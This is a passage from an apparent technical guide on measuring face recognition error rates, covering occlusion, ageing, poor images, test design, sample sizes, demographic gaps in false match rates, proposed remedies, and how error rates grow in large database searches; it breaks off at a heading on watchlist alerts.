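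Covering part of a face mainly causes missed matches, and covering the eyes does more damage than covering the mouth. Hsu and colleagues drew a black block, 20 pixels high and 50 or 60 wide, over the eyes or mouth in the IJB-B test images, which were cropped to 112 by 112 pixels. The table gives the share of mated pairs matched at an FMR of one in 10,000, with the same percent-sign mistake corrected.

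| Loss | No block | Mouth covered | Eyes covered |
|---|---|---|---|
| SphereFace | 81.3% | 56.8% | 20.8% |
| CosFace | 89.1% | 77.8% | 59.7% |
| ArcFace | 92.6% | 87.8% | 81.4% |

Further training on photographs with the same kind of blocks raised ArcFace's accuracy to 91.0% with the mouth covered and 89.9% with the eyes covered. Real masks and sunglasses vary much more than black rectangles, so the gain may be smaller in practice.

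Covering part of the face can also cause false matches. Grother quotes Apple's warning that wearing a mask further raises the chance of Face ID confusing twins or siblings.

### Years between photographs

Ageing lowers the similarity scores between photos of the same person and so causes missed matches, but there is no obvious reason it would make strangers look more alike. To measure this effect, Grother and colleagues enrolled the earliest mugshot of each of 3.1 million adults and searched with 10.3 million later ones, taken up to 18 years afterwards. For every algorithm, ageing raised the miss rate considerably more than enlarging the gallery to 12 million people did. The more accurate algorithms made fewer errors after 18 years than middling ones made after four.

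Matching photographs of a person at different ages is harder when some were taken in childhood. Hsu and colleagues tested ArcFace on FG-Net, a set of photographs of 82 people at ages from newborn to 69. ArcFace matched 52.3% of 5,693 pairs of photographs showing the same person at different ages, at a false match rate that was probably one in 1,000. This was ArcFace's lowest score in the study, but it has little relevance to a system that compares adults with photographs a few years old.

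An old algorithm can fail where a new one succeeds. Grother gives the example of two photographs of John Lennon taken about five years apart. An algorithm from 2014 gave them a similarity score so low that 48% of non-mated pairs (photographs of two different people) would score at least as high. An algorithm from 2024 gave them a score that fewer than one non-mated pair in 2 million would reach. A test of the developer's latest version is therefore a poor guide to how an installation that nobody has updated will perform.

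### How very poor images cause false matches

Face recognition software can give two different people a high similarity score when an image is very poor. Grother cites a 32-by-24-pixel face image that scored highly against a picture of someone else. He warns that such images can raise the false match rate above what the threshold is supposed to allow.

A simplified model shows one way this can happen. Suppose a blurred image's embedding, before rescaling, is the sum of two arrows at right angles. One has length i and depends on the person. The other has length b and points the same way for every blurred image. If two strangers' personal arrows are also at right angles, the cosine between their blurred images is

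cos θ = b² / (i² + b²)

With no blur, the blur component b is 0, and so is the cosine between two strangers' images. If blur shrinks the identity component i from 1 to 0.5 and raises b to 0.5, that cosine rises to 0.5, well above the threshold of 0.35 in City Sentinel. The same blur also lowers mated scores, so a blurred image and a sharp one of the same person would score about 0.71 instead of 1.

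Real networks are more complicated than this, and shared blur may not explain Grother's example, because the second picture was much larger (142 by 142 pixels). Training may also have included few faces as small as 32 by 24 pixels, which would make the network's output for them unpredictable.

Grother advises keeping such images out of the network. An operator can set a minimum face size or quality score and reject anything below it. Raising the match threshold instead would make the system miss more matches among good photographs. A police officer who uploads an unsuitable image for a search also risks a false match.

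### Images in which the software finds no face

Testers count images in which the detector finds no face separately, as failures to enrol (photographs for the database) or to acquire (later probes), so the FNMR covers only the faces the software managed to process. If a fraction f of mated attempts fail in this way, the total share that fail is

f + (1 − f) × FNMR

The table compares two settings of an imaginary detector on 1,000 mated attempts. The strict setting rejects any face it is unsure about.

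| Detector setting | No face found | Missed by the matcher | FNMR | All failures |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lenient | 20 | 40 of 980 | 4.1% | 6.0% |
| Strict | 80 | 10 of 920 | 1.1% | 9.0% |

The strict setting cuts the FNMR by almost three quarters, but 50% more people fail overall. It may also reduce false matches, because a face the software never processes can't match anybody.

Removing images can be reasonable. Grother and colleagues removed profile views, tattoos of faces, faces on T-shirts and photographs on background walls from a test of frontal mugshots, and every algorithm's miss rate fell. But an agency whose own database contains such pictures should expect a higher error rate than in the cleaned test.

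Accidentally leaving images out of a test can produce absurd results. In the Hurtik and Sochor benchmark, a compression method called mbt2018 seemed to work better with smaller files, as ArcFace's equal error rate (EER) was 2.50% at 1,024 bytes and 1.33% at 512. The tests at those two sizes used only the crops with a stored compressed file, a small group that was easier to compress. At 768 and 960 bytes, where the tests included every crop, the EER was between 0.13% and 0.21%.

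### Building a test set for the intended use

A local test should copy the comparisons that the system will make:

1. Write down the cameras, the source of the reference photographs, the usual number of years between the two, and whether the task is verification or a search.
2. Take probes from those cameras and references from the real database, or from photographs made in the same way. Artificial blur and black blocks can add to these images but shouldn't replace them.
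3. Establish who is in each image without using face recognition, for example by filming volunteers who sign in. If staff use the software to find mated pairs, the pairs it misses will never enter the test.
4. Form non-mated pairs from the same kinds of image, and check the highest-scoring ones for wrong labels. In mugshot searches, Grother attributes high scores between supposedly different people to one person filed under two identities, and to twins and siblings. Correct the wrong labels, but keep the twins and siblings.
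5. Keep every image that the system would receive in use, and report failures to find a face alongside the FNMR.
6. Split the people into two groups. Use the first to find the threshold that gives the required FMR, then measure both error rates on the second. NIST lists an FMR that stays stable when the data change among the properties of a good algorithm, so a tester shouldn't assume that a supplier's threshold has it.
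7. Report results separately for conditions that matter, such as day and night. A good average can hide a camera that hardly works after dark.

The number of pairs a test needs depends on the error rate and the precision required. If errors are rare and independent, a count of k errors has a relative standard error of about 1/√k. With 30 errors this is 18%, so a 90% confidence interval runs about 30% either side of the measured rate. For that precision, the number of pairs needed is 30 divided by the expected error rate. The last column, which applies to non-mated pairs, gives the number of people needed if the tester has one photograph of each and compares everyone with everyone else.

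| Expected error rate | Pairs needed | People needed for that many non-mated pairs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3,000 | 78 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 30,000 | 245 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 300,000 | 775 |
| 1 in a million | 30 million | 7,750 |

Error rates measured on smaller samples are very uncertain. Four misses in 200 mated pairs give an FNMR of 2%, but the 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.5% to 5%. Hurtik and Sochor say that an FMR of one in 10,000 cannot be estimated from 3,375 non-mated pairs, because at that rate they would produce only about 0.34 false matches on average. They also warn that an EER of 0.00%, which some of their smallest tests have, does not mean recognition is error-free.

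The number of people in a test matters as well as the number of pairs, because pairs that reuse the same faces are less independent. Hurtik and Sochor's everyday photographs yielded a sample of 5 million non-mated pairs, but they show only 105 people, who can form 5,460 different pairings. To allow for this, a tester can draw people at random from the test set, with repeats allowed, until the sample has as many people as the original. The tester can then recalculate the error rate for about 1,000 such samples and report the range that contains the middle 95% of the results.

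## Measuring error rates for each demographic group

A face recognition system can meet its advertised error rates on average and still make many more errors with some groups than with others. A demographic differential is a difference in error rate between groups defined by sex, age, ethnicity or region of birth. Testers measure it by setting a single threshold for everyone and counting the errors within each group.

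Comparisons of error rates between demographic groups use a single threshold because working systems do. According to NIST's December 2025 slides, *Context and Explanation of the Demographics Leaderboard*, a system usually cannot change its threshold to suit the person in the photograph.

### How an average hides one group's errors

The table shows an invented test of two groups at the same threshold.

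| Group | Non-mated pairs | False matches | FMR | Mated pairs | Missed | FNMR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 900,000 | 10 | 1 in 90,000 | 9,000 | 180 | 2% |
| B | 100,000 | 90 | 1 in 1,100 | 1,000 | 20 | 2% |
| Everyone | 1,000,000 | 100 | 1 in 10,000 | 10,000 | 200 | 2% |

A supplier could truthfully advertise a false match rate (FMR) of 1 in 10,000 even though two strangers from group B are 81 times as likely to match as two from group A. Group B supplies only a tenth of the pairs, so the overall FMR is far below group B's own rate. The false non-match rate (FNMR) does not reveal this difference, because it is the same for both groups.

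Many academic papers would miss this gap too, because they set a separate threshold for each group to equalise the FMRs and then compare the FNMRs. In the example, they would raise group B's threshold and lower group A's. The paper would then show no gap in FMR, but group B would still have a higher FMR than group A in any system with one threshold. Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka (2019), in *Face Recognition Vendor Test (FRVT) Part 3*, criticise this practice and recommend reporting both error rates for each group at a fixed threshold.

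The rule of 30 errors from the previous section applies to each group separately. Measuring an expected FMR of 1 in 10,000 therefore requires about 775 people in each group, or nearly 39,000 for a test with 50 groups.

### Which strangers to compare

The FMR also depends on how testers pair up strangers. In June 2026, Grother showed results for the algorithm innovatrics_011 on men aged 20 to 35 from 22 countries, all at the same threshold. The table gives the FMR for six countries when both men in a pair were born in the same country.

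| Country of birth of both men | FMR |
|---|---|
| Poland | 1 in 24,000 |
| China | 1 in 3,900 |
| India | 1 in 3,700 |
| Mexico | 1 in 2,600 |
| Vietnam | 1 in 1,600 |
| Ghana | 1 in 1,550 |

When one man was from Poland and the other from Ghana, the FMR was no more than about one in a million. Suppose a tester took equal numbers of men from these two countries and paired them at random. Half the pairs would have one man from each country and would almost never match, so the overall FMR would be about 1 in 5,800, just over a quarter of the rate between two Ghanaian men. Adding women and other age groups would probably lower the overall rate further.

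NIST therefore pairs people of the same sex, age group and region of birth. These pairs, like the lookalike pairs in FGLFW, are closer to the comparisons a system makes in use. A police database, for example, usually contains many people who share a suspect's sex, age and origin.

The nominal FMR at the threshold in Grother's example was 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000. All six groups in the table had a higher rate.

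### Measures of the gap

Testers often reduce the rates for all groups to one number, and they have several ways of doing so:

- **Worst-to-best ratio:** the highest group rate divided by the lowest.
- **Maximum over geometric mean:** the highest rate divided by the geometric mean, which is the nth root of the product of all n rates.
- **Gini coefficient:** a measure that economists use for inequality of income. It is 0 when all groups have the same rate and approaches 1 when one group has nearly all the errors.

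The international standard for demographic testing, ISO/IEC 19795-10, requires the last two. Linghu and colleagues give its formula for the Gini coefficient of n groups:

G = n/(n − 1) × Σ|FMRᵢ − FMRⱼ| / (2n² × mean FMR)

where the sum runs over every ordered pair of groups i and j.

For the six countries above, the worst-to-best ratio is about 15, the ratio of the maximum to the geometric mean is 2.3, and the Gini coefficient is 0.38. A supplier who wants the gap to look small can quote 2.3 where a critic might quote 15. Two figures are comparable only if they use the same measure and the same groups.

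The worst-to-best ratio also depends heavily on the group with the fewest errors. Paravision's *A Critical Choice*, a supplier's analysis of NIST's results, lists three algorithms with an FMR of zero in their best group. Their ratios would be infinite, however low the FMR was in their worst group.

None of these measures shows how common errors are. A ratio of 2 could mean error rates of 1 in 10 and 1 in 20, or 1 in 1 billion and 1 in 2 billion. A useful report therefore gives each group's FMR and FNMR as well as any summary number.

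### NIST's 2019 study

The best-known study of how error rates differ between demographic groups is the 2019 report by Grother, Ngan and Hanaoka. They ran 189 algorithms from 99 developers on 18.27 million photographs of 8.49 million people. The photographs came from US mugshots, visa applications, applications for immigration benefits and border crossings. The mugshots had records of race, but for the other photographs the researchers used country of birth as a stand-in. They limited this part of the study to 24 countries with relatively little long-distance immigration.

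FMRs often differed between groups by factors of 10 to more than 100, while FNMRs often differed by factors of less than 3. In the good-quality immigration photographs, FMRs were highest for people from West Africa, East Africa and East Asia, and lowest for Eastern Europeans. However, some algorithms developed in China had low FMRs for East Asian faces. In the US mugshots, FMRs were highest for American Indians and were also raised for African American and Asian people.

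Women had higher FMRs than men across algorithms and collections, although this gap was smaller than the one between races. Children and elderly people had higher rates than middle-aged adults.

The pattern for missed matches was different and depended on the photographs. In mugshots, black and white people had the lowest FNMRs, and Asian people and American Indians had higher ones. In the poorer border photographs, people born in Africa and the Caribbean generally had the highest FNMRs. A claim that a system "works worse" for a group is therefore incomplete unless it specifies the type of error and the type of photograph.

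The study is now seven years old, and developers have replaced the algorithms it tested. Its figures are useful as history, but they can't show how a current product performs.

### NIST's more recent results

FMRs still varied much more than FNMRs in later NIST results. In 2022, according to Biometric Update's *NIST seeks feedback on measurement of biometric bias*, the worst group's FNMR was nearly always between one and two times the geometric mean. The worst group's FMR ranged from just over 6 to more than 300 times the geometric mean.

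More recently, the Federation of American Scientists' *Face Recognition Performance, Bias, and the Limits of Technical Fixes* (2026) claimed that a top system in March 2025 was 358 times as likely to confuse two West African women over 65 as two Eastern European men between 35 and 50. It attributes the figure to NIST. The FMRs were about 1 in 50 and 1 in 15,000 respectively, a ratio of 300, so the 358 presumably comes from the unrounded rates.

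The claim fits the table on NIST's *FRTE Demographics* page, last updated on 5 March 2025. For each one-to-one algorithm, NIST divides people into 50 groups (five regions of birth, five age groups and two sexes) and lists the lowest FMR, the highest FMR and the ratio between them. The figure of 358 is the ratio between the highest and lowest FMRs among those 50 groups, so it doesn't mean that the system was 358 times worse for Africans or for women.

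NIST sets the threshold for this table at an overall FMR of 0.00003, or 1 in 33,000. The best group's rate, 1 in 15,000, is about twice that. An average can't be lower than every rate that goes into it, so the overall figure presumably includes pairs of people who are less alike.

The Federation of American Scientists warns that there is less data on narrow groups such as West African women over 65, and that dividing one uncertain rate by another makes the result more uncertain. But broader comparisons suggest that the figure of 358 is not just due to chance. Across the ten most accurate systems, the FMR was on average 23 times as high for West Africans as for Eastern Europeans, 4.6 times as high for women as for men, and 2.9 times as high for people over 65 as for those aged 20 to 35. If these three effects simply multiplied, West African women over 65 would have an FMR about 307 times that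 of Eastern European men aged 20 to 35.

Wrong labels can't explain a rate of 1 in 50 either. If 100 people in a group of 10,000 also appeared under a second name, only about two in a million random pairs labelled as different people would actually show the same person.

NIST has also published results for searches of a gallery. The usual measure is the false positive identification rate (FPIR), the share of searches for people who are not in the gallery that still return someone. The next table shows examples from NIST's December 2025 slides beside the one-to-one results.

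| Algorithm | Comparison | Gap in false positives |
|---|---|---|
| Top one-to-one system, March 2025 | West African women over 65 and Eastern European men aged 35 to 50 | 358 times |
| Average of the top ten, March 2025 | West Africans and Eastern Europeans | 23 times |
| innovatrics_011, shown in June 2026 | Ghanaian and Polish men aged 20 to 35 | 15 times |
| Search example, December 2025 | East Asian and Eastern European women | About 200 times |
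| Search example, December 2025 | West African and Eastern European women | About 19 times |
| Search example, December 2025 | Other women and Eastern European women | No more than 3 times |

The search figures partly depend on who is in the gallery. NIST's test gallery has 94,115 East Asian women, 27,994 Eastern European women and 10,675 West African women. An East Asian woman's photograph therefore has 3.4 times as many chances to match someone from her own group as an Eastern European woman's does. If false matches come mainly from the person's own group and rise in proportion to its size, the factor of 200 for East Asian women falls to about 60 for each comparison, and the factor of 19 for West African women rises to about 50 because the gallery has so few of them. The same algorithm would show different gaps with a different gallery, and NIST warns against applying its figures to other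 galleries.

The rates themselves can also be high. For one search algorithm, at a threshold with a nominal FPIR of 1 in 500, Grother highlights a rate of 1 in 16 for East Asian women and about 1 in 1,300 for Eastern European men. Testers have also found similar gaps in UK police searches (covered in a later section).

Many police searches use no threshold and return a fixed number of candidates, such as 50. The false positive identification rate (FPIR) is then 100% for every group, and the outcome depends on the people who review the list.

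### Equal accuracy on RFW and BFW

Academic researchers mostly use two public test sets. Racial Faces in the Wild (RFW) has four groups, labelled Caucasian, African, Asian and Indian. Each group has 3,000 mated pairs and 3,000 difficult non-mated pairs drawn from within the group. Balanced Faces in the Wild (BFW) splits four similar ethnic groups by sex, making eight groups, and normally uses random non-mated pairs.

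The usual RFW score is accuracy at the threshold that works best for each group, so groups with equal accuracy can have different FMRs at a shared threshold. Suppose that in group A all mated pairs score above 0.40 and all non-mated pairs score below 0.30, and that every score in group B is 0.15 higher. A threshold of 0.35 for group A and 0.50 for group B gives both groups 100% accuracy. With a shared threshold of 0.35, group A still has no errors, but non-mated pairs in group B that score between 0.35 and 0.45 will match.

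Bultygov and colleagues found this pattern in real models. They compared all the photographs within each RFW group, which gave about 50 million non-mated pairs per group, and set one threshold so that the Caucasian group had an FMR of 1 in 1,000. The last three columns of the table show false matches per 1,000 non-mated pairs in the other groups.

| Model | Accuracy in the four groups | African | Asian | Indian |
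|---|---|---|---|---|
| CosFace, 50 layers, Glint360K | 98.1% to 99.5% | 8.8 | 7.7 | 6.0 |
| AdaFace, 50 layers, WebFace4M | 96.7% to 98.6% | 7.7 | 5.8 | 5.6 |
| AdaFace, 100 layers, WebFace12M | 98.6% to 99.4% | 6.7 | 4.8 | 5.4 |

The largest AdaFace network is at least 98.5% accurate in every group, yet its FMR is about five to seven times as high for the other groups as for the Caucasian one. The CosFace network has more even accuracy than the 50-layer AdaFace network but larger gaps in FMR, so ranking the two by accuracy would favour the wrong one. (The paper's table lists the highest accuracy under the Asian group, although its other results put that group last, so the column labels may be in the wrong order.)

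Linghu and colleagues found a similar conflict when they trained ArcFace networks on equal numbers of images from four ethnic groups. The table gives the standard deviation of accuracy between groups on RFW, in percentage points, and the Gini coefficient of the FMR on three test sets. In every column, a lower number means more equal results.

| Network | Accuracy spread, RFW | Gini of FMR, RFW | Gini of FMR, BFW | Gini of FMR, VGGFace2 |
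|---|---|---|---|---|
| ArcFace, 50 layers | 0.93 | 0.64 | 0.44 | 0.79 |
| ArcFace, 100 layers | 0.67 | 0.88 | 0.64 | 0.87 |

The larger network's accuracy is more equal across groups than the smaller network's, but its false match rate (FMR) at one threshold is less equal on all three sets. A 50-layer AdaFace network had a Gini coefficient of 0.94 on RFW, higher than that of either ArcFace network.

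However, the RFW figures for FMR are very imprecise. Throughout the paper they change in steps of about 0.06, as the formula gives when four equal groups share 11 false matches. AdaFace's 0.94 would then mean that ten of the 11 were in one group and one was in another. Eleven false matches are too few to show that AdaFace is less fair than ArcFace. The agreement between all three test sets is better evidence for the effect of network size.

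### Proposed causes

Poor photographs are a good explanation for why some groups have more missed matches than others. NIST gives the examples of too little light on dark skin or too much on fair skin, and of faces photographed from above or below because staff don't adjust the camera for very short or tall people. The 2019 results support this explanation. Black people had some of the lowest FNMRs in mugshots, which police take with a standard lighting arrangement, but people born in Africa had some of the highest in border photographs. Better lighting and cameras should therefore narrow the gap.

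Exposure is a poor explanation for the large gaps in false match rate (FMR) between groups, because they also occur with excellent photographs. NIST says false matches happen mainly because faces are anatomically similar, and that FMRs can also differ because a group is under-represented in the training data.

These two causes are hard to separate because how similar two faces look to a network depends on the features it learned from its training data. The Federation of American Scientists gives the extreme example of a network trained on images of only one black person. The network would probably learn to associate dark skin with that person, and would not learn to tell black people apart.

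The algorithms developed in China are the best evidence that training data contributes to the differences between groups. Several of them had a low FMR on East Asian faces, whereas every algorithm would have a high one if those faces were simply more alike. A 2011 study cited by the Federation of American Scientists similarly found that Western algorithms were more accurate on Caucasian faces and East Asian algorithms were more accurate on East Asian faces. This evidence isn't conclusive, because developers in different countries may also differ in ways other than their training data.

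Training on equal numbers of photographs from each group probably reduces the gap, but a considerable one remains. Linghu and colleagues trained the same 50-layer ArcFace network on a balanced collection and on a larger unbalanced one. On BFW, the Gini coefficient of the FMR was 0.44 with balanced data and 0.82 with unbalanced data. On RFW it was 0.64 with both, although that comparison again rests on about 11 false matches.

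One reason may be that balanced collections are unequal in other ways. The Federation of American Scientists says researchers later found that Asian and Indian faces appeared consistently larger than the others in BUPT-Balancedface, the collection that Linghu and colleagues used. Broad labels such as "Asian" can also hide an imbalance between groups such as Chinese and Japanese people.

### Remedies proposed in 2026

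The simplest remedy is to raise the threshold until the group with the highest FMR meets the required rate. This needs no new model, but the system will miss more mated pairs in every group. A separate threshold for each group would avoid some of these misses, but the system would have to know or guess each person's group.

Three methods from 2026 try to reduce the gap without requiring anyone's group when the system is in use.

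**DenseFace**, described earlier, changes only the comparison score. For each photograph, it finds the 128 most similar people in a reference set of 54,000 and estimates how tightly their embeddings cluster. The reference set has equal numbers of people from each sex and ethnic group. Two faces whose embeddings lie in a crowded area need a higher cosine similarity to get the same score as two in a sparse area. Bultygov and colleagues found that the embeddings of women and of people from the non-Caucasian groups tended to lie in more crowded areas.

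With the 100-layer AdaFace network, DenseFace cut the FMR for the African group from 6.7 to 1.7 times the Caucasian rate, for the Asian group from 4.8 to 1.2 times, and for the Indian group from 5.4 to 1.4 times. At an FMR of 1 in 1,000, the network matched an average of 99.59% of mated pairs both before and after the change. With the CosFace network, the method overcorrected, and the FMR for the Asian group fell from 7.7 times the Caucasian rate to less than half of it.

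The results depend strongly on how many similar people, or neighbours, DenseFace looks for. With the 50-layer AdaFace network, the FMR for the African group was 0.03 times the Caucasian rate with 10 neighbours, 1.1 times with 128 and 4.5 times with 1,024. The researchers compared these settings on RFW, so the RFW results probably look slightly better than they should. On another test set, RB-WebFace, DenseFace narrowed the gap for a 50-layer AdaFace network, but the Asian group's FMR was still 2.4 times the Caucasian rate, down from 5.2.

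**Demographic contrastive training** changes the network instead. Linghu and colleagues added the loss described earlier, which pushes apart the most similar strangers from the same demographic group during training. On BFW, the Gini coefficient of the FMR fell from 0.64 to 0.34 with a 100-layer network and from 0.44 to 0.42 with a 50-layer one. The share of mated pairs that the larger network matched also rose, from 78.0% to 79.9%. On RFW, the 50-layer network's coefficient fell from 0.64 to 0.58, about as much as it would if a single false match moved from one group to another.

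This method needs no extra computation once the network is in use, but developers have to train the network from scratch on photographs with ethnicity labels. The collection used here has 1.3 million photographs, far fewer than WebFace42M, which has no reliable ethnicity labels.

**Adaptive calibration** converts each cosine into an estimated probability that the two photographs show the same person. *Adaptive Calibration for Fair and Performant Facial Recognition* (Brown and Russell, 2026) addresses the problem that the same cosine corresponds to different probabilities for different groups. With FaceNet on RFW, an ordinary conversion overestimated the probability for Asian pairs and underestimated it for Caucasian pairs. The paper's method trains a small model that uses both the cosine and the midpoint of the two embeddings, so the conversion can vary across the embedding space.

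Brown and Russell measure success mainly by the probability that a random mated pair scores higher than a random non-mated pair from the same group, and report the result for the worst group. On RFW, one version of the method raised the worst group's figure from 0.963 to 0.974 for a 100-layer ArcFace network and from 0.976 to 0.982 for AdaFace. All four groups improved in both cases. On BFW, the same version raised the worst group's figure from 0.952 to 0.959 for ArcFace, but only from 0.948 to 0.949 for AdaFace.

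Part of the ArcFace gain may come from poorly prepared photographs. The original ArcFace embeddings in the study were 82% accurate on Labeled Faces in the Wild (LFW), and calibration raised this to about 84%. When the researchers aligned the faces properly and computed new embeddings with a 50-layer ArcFace network, accuracy was 98.8% and calibration made almost no difference. In a follow-up test on RFW, a 100-layer network started at 0.9903 for its worst group and gained only 0.0008.

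DenseFace has the most direct evidence for users worried about false matches, because its developers measured each group's false match rate (FMR) at the same threshold. Adaptive calibration's main score combines results across all thresholds, so it could improve even if the FMR at a strict threshold hardly changed.

### The argument that the best algorithms have small gaps

Soon after NIST's 2019 study, some commentators argued that reports of bias had lumped good algorithms together with bad ones. *The Critics Were Wrong* (2020), from the Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a US think tank, makes this case by pointing out that anyone could submit an algorithm to NIST, and that the worst ones missed up to 99% of mated pairs. It argues that the most accurate algorithms had very small gaps between demographic groups, and that government agencies should buy only these.

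ITIF looked at 17 of the most accurate one-to-one algorithms. All had an FNMR of 0.49% or less for black women and 0.85% or less for white men. At a threshold that gave white men an FMR of 1 in 10,000, more than half had an FMR of 3 in 10,000 or less for black men, Asian men and white women. NIST had also found some highly accurate search algorithms with no detectable gap in false positives.

ITIF also argues that ratios can make rare errors sound common. One algorithm had an FMR 13 times as high for American Indian women as for white men, but the higher rate was still just over one false match in 10,000 comparisons.

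The argument is strong for missed matches, where gaps are still fairly small, but much weaker for false matches. ITIF allows a threefold gap in its figures, and up to eight of the 17 algorithms exceeded that gap for at least one of the three groups. ITIF also says seven algorithms had no bias at another threshold, but that comparison leaves out black and Asian women.

More recent data are harder to reconcile with it. The FMRs of the ten most accurate systems of March 2025 differed by an average factor of 23 between West Africans and Eastern Europeans. The top system's FMR for its worst group, about 1 in 50, is also high in absolute terms. A low overall error rate therefore doesn't guarantee a small gap. NIST ranks its one-to-one algorithms by FNMR, so an algorithm can rank highly by missing very few mated pairs even if its false matches fall mainly on one group.

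Some algorithms have small gaps between groups. One of NIST's search examples from December 2025 has a gap of no more than a factor of three between groups of women. Paravision says its algorithm had the lowest worst-group FMR among the 25 most accurate in NIST's one-to-one test, in a comparison that Biometric Update's article *Paravision emphasizes importance of FMR Max in fight against biometric bias* dates to June 2024. The worst group for Paravision's algorithm was Eastern European males aged 12 to 20, while for all the other suppliers it was West African women aged 65 to 99. The next best supplier's worst-group FMR was more than five times as high as Paravision's, and the highest was more than 24 times as high. Paravision chose this measure itself, but the comparison shows that accurate algorithms can differ greatly in how often they produce false matches for their worst group.

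The Federation of American Scientists also quotes the chief scientist of a leading face recognition company, who says that in practice the gap between racial groups is a factor of about 1.5. The figure came from a private conversation, so outsiders can't check which groups, photographs and threshold it refers to. The federation also found that some developers who had submitted several versions to NIST had reduced their gaps over time, while others had increased them.

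A buyer should therefore ask for the worst group's FMR at the threshold the product will use, and for the names of the groups tested. According to Security World Market's *Idemia reinforces position with top NIST test results*, Idemia described its 2026 search results as "top tier in fairness", but such a phrase can't replace this information.

### The 34% error rate for darker-skinned women

*Gender Shades*, a 2018 study by Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru, tested commercial software that guesses a person's sex from one photograph. The software labelled about 34% of the darker-skinned women in the test as men. Articles often give this figure as the error rate of face recognition for darker-skinned women, which the study did not measure.

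The study didn't test matching, so its 34% can't be converted into an FMR or FNMR. Grother and colleagues complained in 2019 that people were widely citing such studies as evidence about face recognition, and recommended that anyone reporting bias always name the type of software tested.

The mistake can make matching software seem either worse or better than it is. An FMR of 34% would make a recognition system useless, and even the rate for West African women over 65, 1 in 50, is far lower. Evidence that a supplier's software now guesses women's sex correctly also doesn't establish that its matching software has a low FMR for them.

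## Working out the errors in a search of a large database

A model can do well on pairs of photographs and still be useless for searching a database. On Labeled Faces in the Wild, FaceNet judged 99.63% of pairs correctly, with a false match rate of about 1 in 330. A national police database can hold 19 million photographs, and searching that many at the same threshold would return about 58,000 photographs of the wrong people.

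NIST points out that even when the person is in the gallery, the algorithm has to give everybody else in it a low score.

### How testers measure FPIR and FNIR

Searches have their own pair of error rates:

- false positive identification rate (FPIR) = searches for people not in the gallery that return anyone scoring T or more ÷ all searches for people not in the gallery
- false negative identification rate (FNIR) = searches for people in the gallery that fail to return them with a score of T or more ÷ all searches for people in the gallery

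A search that returns 50 strangers adds no more to the FPIR than a search that returns one. Neither the FPIR nor the FNIR counts the strangers returned alongside the right person in a successful search, so a reviewer may have many faces to look through even when both rates are low.

Both rates can change with the size of the gallery. NIST (2021) writes them as FPIR(N, T) and FNIR(N, R, T), where N is the number of people in the gallery, T is the threshold and R is the number of candidates someone examines. An FPIR is incomplete without the gallery size, just as a true accept rate is incomplete without its FMR.

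### From one comparison to millions

Suppose the system compares the probe separately with each of N gallery images, and the person is not among them. Each comparison stays below the threshold with probability 1 − FMR. If the comparisons are independent, the probability that all of them stay below it is (1 − FMR) multiplied by itself N times, so

FPIR ≈ 1 − (1 − FMR)ᴺ

When N × FMR is much smaller than 1, FPIR is close to N × FMR. The table applies the formula to NIST's usual FMR of one in a million. The last column gives the FMR needed for an FPIR of 1%.

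| Gallery images | Average false matches per search | FPIR | FMR needed for an FPIR of 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.001 | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.01 | 1% | 1 in 1 million |
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 9.5% | 1 in 10 million |
| 1 million | 1 | 63% | 1 in 100 million |
| 19 million | 19 | Almost 100% | 1 in 1.9 billion |

With 19 million images, an FMR of one in a million gives an average of 19 false matches per search. The probability that a search produces none is about one in 180 million. To reduce the FPIR to 1%, the FMR would have to be about 5 in 10 billion, or nearly 2,000 times lower. To show that a system had reached that rate, a tester using the 3/n rule would need almost 6 billion independent non-mated pairs with no false matches.

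Reaching such a low FMR would also make the system miss more people. The large transformer described earlier already missed up to 19% of mated pairs at an FMR of one in a million, and by the formula that FMR gives an FPIR of 1% in a gallery of only 10,000 images.

### Where the formula fails

The average number of false matches is N × FMR even if the comparisons are not independent, provided the FMR is the average for the comparisons in the search. The formula for FPIR assumes independence, but all the comparisons in a search share the same probe, so a blurred probe, or one of a person with a very common type of face, may score highly against many strangers at once.

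Suppose, as an extreme example, that 1% of probes have an FMR of 1 in 10,000 and the rest never cause a false match. The average FMR is still one in a million, and a search of 19 million images still returns an average of 19 strangers. But 99% of searches return none, while the other 1% return about 1,900 each. The FPIR is therefore 1%, although the formula gives almost 100%.

Bunching like this makes the formula's answer too high. The answer will be too low if the FMR was measured on pairs of people who look less alike than those in the search. NIST gives an invented example of a gallery with 20,000 women and 80,000 men, where two women falsely match at a rate of 1 in 100,000, two men at 1 in 10 million, and a woman and a man never. Multiplying each group's FMR by the group's size gives an FPIR of 20% for women who aren't in the gallery and 0.8% for men who aren't. The full formula gives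 18% for women.

Some search algorithms don't make N separate comparisons. NIST describes one method that adjusts each score according to the probe's other scores in the same gallery, and another that arranges the gallery into a structure such as a graph, so that the search can find likely matches without checking every image. With these methods, the score for two photographs can depend on who else is in the gallery, and the FPIR may stay flat as the gallery grows. NIST advises testers not to assume that a search works as a series of one-to-one comparisons, and to test it separately. A buyer should therefore ask for an FPIR measured on a gallery of about the intended size, and use the formula only as a first check.

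### Ranked lists and thresholds

Everything so far assumes a system that reports only candidates at or above a threshold, which NIST calls identification. In what NIST calls investigation, as in the police searches mentioned earlier, the system always returns a fixed number of candidates for a person to review, so the FPIR is 100%.

Tests without a threshold often report rank-one accuracy, the share of searches that put the right person first. Testers can calculate it only from searches for people who are in the gallery, because other searches have no correct match to rank. Suppose a system has a rank-one accuracy of 99.9% and an agency runs 1,000 searches. If all 1,000 people are in the gallery, about 999 of the top candidates will be correct. If only 100 are, about 100 will be correct and about 900 will be the wrong person, even though the rank-one accuracy is still 99.9%.

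A longer list helps when the right person is in the database but not ranked first, but it also shows the reviewer more innocent people. If the database holds one photograph per person, a list of 50 contains at least 49 wrong faces, so 1,000 searches show reviewers at least 49,000.

The score can help separate true candidates from false ones, but less reliably for poor or old photographs. NIST (2019) found that for at least 5% of images the search often succeeded, but with a score too weak to distinguish true matches from false positives. These searches count as successes in a test of rank-one accuracy but as misses in one with a high threshold.

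An operator can also turn a search with a threshold into one that always returns somebody. Grother illustrates a procedure he associates with the company Clearview AI. A search with a threshold of 45 returns nothing, so the operator lowers the threshold to 42 and gets two leads, with scores of 43.1 and 42.8. The error rate that applies to those leads is the FPIR at 42, which is higher than the FPIR at 45. If operators keep lowering the threshold until somebody appears, the FPIR is 100% again, whatever FPIR is documented for the original threshold.

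### False alerts from a watchlist

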